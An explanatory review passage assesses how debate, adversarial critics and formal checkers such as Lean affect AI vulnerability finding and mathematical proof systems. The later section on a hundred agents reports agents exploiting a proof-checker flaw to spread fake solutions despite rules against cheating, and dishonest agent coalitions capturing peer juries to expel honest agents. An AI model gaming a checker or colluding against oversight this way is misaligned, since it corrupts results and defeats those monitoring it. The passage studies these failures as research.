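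TitanCA shows that a system containing a debate can find real vulnerabilities on a large scale, but not how much the debate contributes. Zhang and colleagues say that the debate catches what single models miss, but they give no figures for the pipeline with and without it. Functions that match a known vulnerability skip the debate, so some of the 203 confirmed flaws may never have gone through it. That total also doesn't show how many reports turned out to be wrong.

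### Agents told to refute

Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote assigns some agents to disprove each suspected flaw. Agarwal developed the method over 31 days in early 2026, working alone and spending about $250 on model use. The targets included encryption libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard.

Agents first search separate parts of a program, using different background material such as past vulnerabilities or recent code changes. Each agent must explain why its finding might be wrong before reporting it. The finding then goes through four stages.

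| Stage | Agents | What they work from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | One advocate, two opponents | Opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning |
| B | Two advocates, three opponents | Some see the full analysis, some only the claim, and one a partial summary |
| C | Agents that run a test | The software itself |
| D | A critic from another model family | A short summary and the relevant places in the code |

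Withholding the advocate's reasoning from some reviewers should keep them from just following it. The critic comes from a different model family because models of the same family often share errors. In work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, this critic found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the original family had approved, as well as three bugs that family had missed.

The final protocol requires a test before anyone reports a vulnerability to a program's developers. Agents can rent a remote machine if the test is impractical to run on an ordinary computer. A suspected vulnerability with a strong argument but no successful test can go to the outside critic only with a warning attached.

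About 171 candidates entered this process, and reviewers rejected roughly 135, or 79%. Four of the rest received CVE identifiers: two in libfuse, one in the colour-management library lcms2 and one in the encryption library OpenSSL. Maintainers also accepted eight security-related fixes that had no identifier. This outside acceptance is good evidence that the method can find real flaws.

The 79% figure is much weaker evidence, because rejecting candidates at random could produce the same rate. About 36 candidates survived, while Agarwal lists around 13 security results. Some of the other fixes were still under review, so the share of survivors that were real is unknown.

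It is also unclear how much each stage contributed. Agarwal estimates that Stage A rejected 63% of all candidates and Stage B rejected 42% of the rest. That is about 134 rejections, which leaves almost none for the test and the outside critic, although Agarwal credits the critic with about five. The percentages are rough and come from one person sorting the records afterwards, so they can't show how much the test added.

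### The flaw that one test disproved

The test became mandatory because of a failure in Agarwal's first work on OpenSSL. Agents reported that the library responded differently to two kinds of faulty message, which could have leaked information to an attacker. Reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously agreed that the flaw was real. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three cases. The two responses reported as different were identical, so the flaw didn't exist.

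Agarwal says in some places that ten agents endorsed the flaw and in others that more than eighty did. Most likely, ten agents reviewed this claim, while the whole OpenSSL project used more than eighty. The difference matters little as evidence because all the reviewers made the same false assumption about what happens after one of the library's internal checks.

Some of the agents in that project were told to attack the claim, which makes the failure more worrying. This didn't help because they accepted the same assumption. Agarwal partly blames a habit from earlier work on the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text. They kept reasoning about OpenSSL even though they could have run it.

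Tests can also be wrong. In work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, an agent wrote a program that appeared to confirm a leak, but the program had detected the result of its own calculation rather than anything the library had revealed. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, but someone still has to check that each test does.

### The flaw that every reviewer rejected

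In lcms2, reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought triggering it required a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overruled them and had an agent search for a smaller file instead of judging the claim again. The agent found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw later received a CVE identifier.

The reviewers treated the smallest file they knew of as the smallest possible one. A failed test can mislead in the same way, because it shows only that one attempt didn't work.

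Agarwal found this mistake only because a person stepped in. Nobody checked a sample of the other rejected candidates, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that argues for any candidate the reviewers unanimously reject, but hasn't tested the idea.

Other limitations make it hard to attribute the results to the method itself. Agarwal, who has expertise in the field, ran every project, chose the targets and could overrule the agents. No experiment removed features one at a time to measure their separate effects. The protocol also changed as Agarwal learned from failures, and the libfuse vulnerabilities were found before it reached its final form. Only the work on lcms2 and wolfSSL used that form consistently, and reviewers rejected 25 of the 30 candidates from that work.

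Adversarial review corrected some errors without a test. Three agents reading the wolfSSL specification made the same mistake about the order of some bytes, and a more capable model that had not seen their reasoning caught it. Reviewers also lowered the severity rating in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured. These results could owe as much to a better model or a fresh look as to the instruction to refute.

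### What testing removes

There may be better data from commercial systems on what a second check achieves, but Agarwal wrote in April 2026 that the designs and false-alarm rates of industrial systems were typically unpublished.

Mitchell (2026) reports figures from the security company Echo in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 remained after Echo removed duplicates, false positives, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker couldn't reach. The drop isn't a false-alarm rate because it includes duplicates.

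The models had rated 55 of the remaining issues as high or critical, but automated tests confirmed only 31 of them at high severity. The models also disagreed widely. They gave one issue three different verdicts: critical from GLM-5.3, high from Mythos, and from GPT-5.6 Sol that it was only documented behaviour. Testing found that its severity was low.

Of the 121 issues, 100 turned up in only one of the three searches, and one turned up in all three. Using several models therefore seems a promising way to find more candidate issues. This is compatible with the evidence that models make the same mistakes, because searching a large program is a different task from judging an existing claim. Models can look in different places and still share a false assumption when they examine the same code.

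## Reports from mathematical proof work

A reader has to check an ordinary written proof by deciding whether each step follows from the ones before it, because the proof can't be run to see whether it works. Most mathematics benchmarks in earlier experiments avoid this difficulty by grading only a final number, but a wrong method can produce the right number. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/36 to 1/6.

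Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained with rewards for right answers still often write invalid proofs and often approve proofs with obvious flaws.

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof by writing the theorem and its proof in the formal language Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic, however confident the writer sounds. Writing proofs this way takes a lot of work. Martin (2026) recounts in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up 129 pages, while the first complete Lean version ran to 13 million lines, partly because it had to prove results that Wiles could cite. Many AI systems therefore write proofs in ordinary language and rely on another model to check them.

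### A writer, a checker and a reviser

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind for International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which require full proofs. One model plays every role, with different instructions for each.

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
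2. It reviews and improves its own work. This also gives it a second allowance of reasoning tokens, because it usually uses up the first.
3. A verifier goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but needs more support.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
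5. The model revises the solution. If it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The verifier checks the new version, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five.

This is closer to repeated critique than to debate. The writer can dispute an objection, but nobody argues before a judge, and the verifier is not rewarded for winning.

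Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems. Its verifier accepts a solution, passes it to a reviser for minor fixes, or sends it back (Google DeepMind, 2026). If no solution passes before the system reaches its limit, Aletheia reports failure.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, explain why Aletheia checks proofs separately. When they separated the finished solution from the reasoning that produced it, the model detected flaws it had missed while writing. One of their guesses is that a long train of thought makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is. That would fit Song's finding that review in a fresh session worked better than a second review in the same session.

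DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by training the verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier for matching those scores. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that weren't there, so they added a second verifier to read the first one's report and judge whether the faults exist. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate. Because the second verifier graded the reports, the improvement may partly reflect its biases.

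When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then based about a quarter of the model's reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment, so that reporting an error earned a higher reward than calling a flawed proof correct.

### How often the checkers are wrong

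Huang and Yang have no figures for their verifier, but they report from long use that it seldom misses critical errors, though it sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) reports further results for two versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports Aletheia's results on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The table shows how many problems Aletheia answered and how many of those answers human experts judged correct.

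| Problems | Answered | Correct among those graded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| FirstProof, version A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, version B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 |

The headline result on FirstProof was six of ten problems solved, but people chose the better of two versions' attempts at each problem. Neither version solved all six on its own.

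In the Erdős result, 68.5% of the accepted answers were fundamentally flawed. This figure differs from the false acceptance rate because it leaves out the wrong answers that the verifier rejected. Even if all 488 unanswered problems ended with a wrong draft that the verifier rejected, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong final drafts, or 22%. The rate per check could be lower, because the verifier may also have rejected several earlier drafts.

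Much of the drop from 96% to 31.5% could come from the problems being harder. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of faulty ones. If half the drafts are sound, 90% of the proofs it accepts are sound. If only 5% of the drafts are sound, that figure falls to 32%, even though the checker is just as accurate. Feng and colleagues also used a weaker base model for the Erdős problems than for the other tests.

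Experts graded only the answers that Aletheia returned, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about how many correct proofs its verifier rejected.

One of the FirstProof failures shows how a flaw can survive several checks. For the seventh problem, Version A's proof applied an Euler characteristic rule that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, without showing that those conditions were met. Aletheia's verifier accepted the proof. A final review by Gemini then marked it as fixable and produced a revised version, which human experts still found critically flawed.

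Experts can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Two of the seven who assessed version B's answer to the eighth problem considered it incomplete. The seven broadly agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much detail a proof needs. Five mathematicians split four to one over an Erdős solution that cited "standard comparison theorems" without specifying which ones. Any error rate for a checker of informal proofs therefore depends partly on who does the grading.

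AI judges can be far too lenient. *QEDBENCH* compares them with expert mathematicians on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had a false acceptance rate of 74.8%, and several others also accepted many flawed proofs. A system that uses such a judge will mostly select proofs that look right.

### Checking again or trying again

Voting works no better for proofs than for programs, since two correct proofs or programs may have little in common. More attempts make it more likely that at least one proof is sound, but picking it out depends on how reliable the checker is.

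Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When an independent group, MathArena, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose its best, the chosen solutions scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The gap is too large to dismiss, but Huang and Yang ran their procedure an unspecified number of times, so the two methods may have used very different amounts of computation. MathArena also tested Huang and Yang's system with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5% and Gemini alone scored 57.7%. That comparison has independent grading but doesn't match the computation either.

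Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel, on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think used the same underlying model and about twice the computation, and it solved eight. This comparison favours Aletheia because the researchers picked problems it had already solved, and a second run of Aletheia might have missed some of them too. On the Olympiad-level test, which avoids that bias, Aletheia scored 93% overall and beat Deep Think at every level of computation they tried. The test has only 30 problems, so this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that separate checking adds something that longer parallel thinking doesn't.

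Repeating a check helps only if the checker can sometimes detect the flaw. Suppose 5% of draft proofs are sound, and a checker accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of faulty ones. If its mistakes are independent from one check to the next, requiring a proof to pass five checks removes almost all the faulty proofs but also rejects 41% of the sound ones. If instead half of the faulty proofs it accepts on a single check contain a flaw it never detects, requiring five checks raises the share of accepted proofs that are sound only from 32% to 38%.

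Shao and colleagues used far more checks. For their hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 drafts and checked each one 64 times. It then paired the 64 best drafts with some of the criticisms, wrote new versions, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of sound proofs, nearly half of sound proofs would fail at least one of the 64, so the system depends on making very few false objections or on revising proofs until the objections stop.

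Experts graded the system's best proofs, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The system also solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO. Shao and colleagues report that all the fully solved problems passed every check, and that when a proof fell short, the model could usually identify the real flaw. This is encouraging evidence about trained checkers, but it comes from only 24 competition problems with known solutions. The Erdős problems were a harder test for Aletheia because most of its drafts were probably wrong.

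### Thousands of agents and one proof checker

The developers' accounts give little support for counting the largest proof efforts of 2026 as successes for debate, even though the agents communicated a great deal.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Each group searched for its own proof, and no judge compared their arguments, so this looks only a little like a debate with assigned sides. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on.

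The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem. Some messages may well have pointed out mistakes, but OpenAI doesn't describe agents reviewing or arguing against each other's work. The published account supports only the conclusion that the agents searched in parallel and shared findings.

The agents had a proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. According to Quanta Magazine, this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI doesn't say how many errors the check found, which would have been a useful measure of how well the agents had checked their own work.

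Agents checked each other in a limited role in Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem had already been proved, and the task was to write the proof in Lean. Anthropic's technical report describes a team of Claude agents that wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. A shared graph linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that agents used it to decide what to prove next.

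Checking statements was a sensible job for critics, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is worth proving. Still, a bad intermediate statement would mostly have wasted time. No agent could have proved a false one, and a true but useless one wouldn't have helped prove the final theorem. The correctness of the result depended on Lean and on that one line.

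In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Their head start included 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Martin describes a lead agent that assigned work to 999 helpers, a shared database where agents claimed tasks and left notes, and a grader that checked each submission. The agents divided the work, and none had to persuade another that its proof was right.

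Models can also take different roles. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a project on the mathematics of plasmas, Gemini wrote the original proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The paper attributes the final guarantee of correctness to the Lean kernel, since neither model could provide it. Gemini also gave advice, but the mathematician in charge didn't find it especially useful.

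Some systems build long arguments without this guarantee. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two, Danus and Ansatz, which add intermediate results to a shared store once a language model has approved them. Small error rates add up over a long argument, as they did for the judge checking 100 steps.

### A hundred agents and their juries

Agents that share results can spread fake ones. In a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 conjectures written in Lean. Import AI (2026) notes that their instructions forbade cheating. tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in a lightweight proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through the shared library to all the remaining problems.

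Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without any person alerting them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the group audited, complained or refused to take part. The critics identified the fraud but didn't stop it from spreading.

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, tested what happens when agents can act on such complaints. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on more than 200 simulations, again with 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures. Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. When agents could review work and impose penalties, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each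 other.

This stopped working when about half the agents formed a dishonest coalition, which could then take over the juries of fellow agents and expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of agents assigned to policing resisted takeover better.

The source of the jurors matters. If 20% of the agents are dishonest and five jurors are picked at random from all the agents, dishonest agents will have a majority on about 6% of juries, and a larger jury makes this rarer. But if half of the agents are dishonest, they will have a majority half of the time, and a larger jury doesn't help. The only solution then is to find jurors somewhere else. Panels of models with the same blind spot have a similar problem, though none of the models is trying to deceive.

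The juries in this study also had an advantage over most reviewers, because software can determine whether a Lean proof is valid. A jury reading informal proofs would have to use its own judgement, so it would probably miss some fraud and punish some honest mistakes. Since the checker accepted the fake proofs in September because of a flaw, fixing that flaw might have done more good than any jury.

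### What formal checking leaves open

A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a familiar fact but is false, or one that is much easier to prove than the intended theorem.

Misunderstood statements were a serious problem in the Erdős study, even without Lean. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 interpreted the question in a way Erdős hadn't intended, which often made it trivial. Often Aletheia had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term, but sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. The website's statement of problem 75, for example, accurately reproduced an error in a paper by Erdős.

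Joseph Myers argued on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help much less in judging whether a correct answer was interesting. That distinction seems fair. Auguste Poiroux explained on Lean Zulip (2025) that people on another project checked the critical Lean statements by hand.

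How much checking a formal statement needs depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can compare one line of Lean with the original. A statement about fluid flow depends on definitions of smoothness, force and energy, and a mistake in any of them could change what the proof means. Critics could be useful because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and a critic can point to a particular line.

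Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a flaw, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof.

The larger limitation is that most mathematics has not been formalised. A proof in Lean can't cite a research paper unless someone has written the paper's result in Lean too. Informal proofs can cite any paper, and models sometimes cite them incorrectly. In one answer, Aletheia credited a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos. The paper exists, but the result isn't in it. A critic would have a better chance of catching this error if it looked up the paper instead of reading only the proof.
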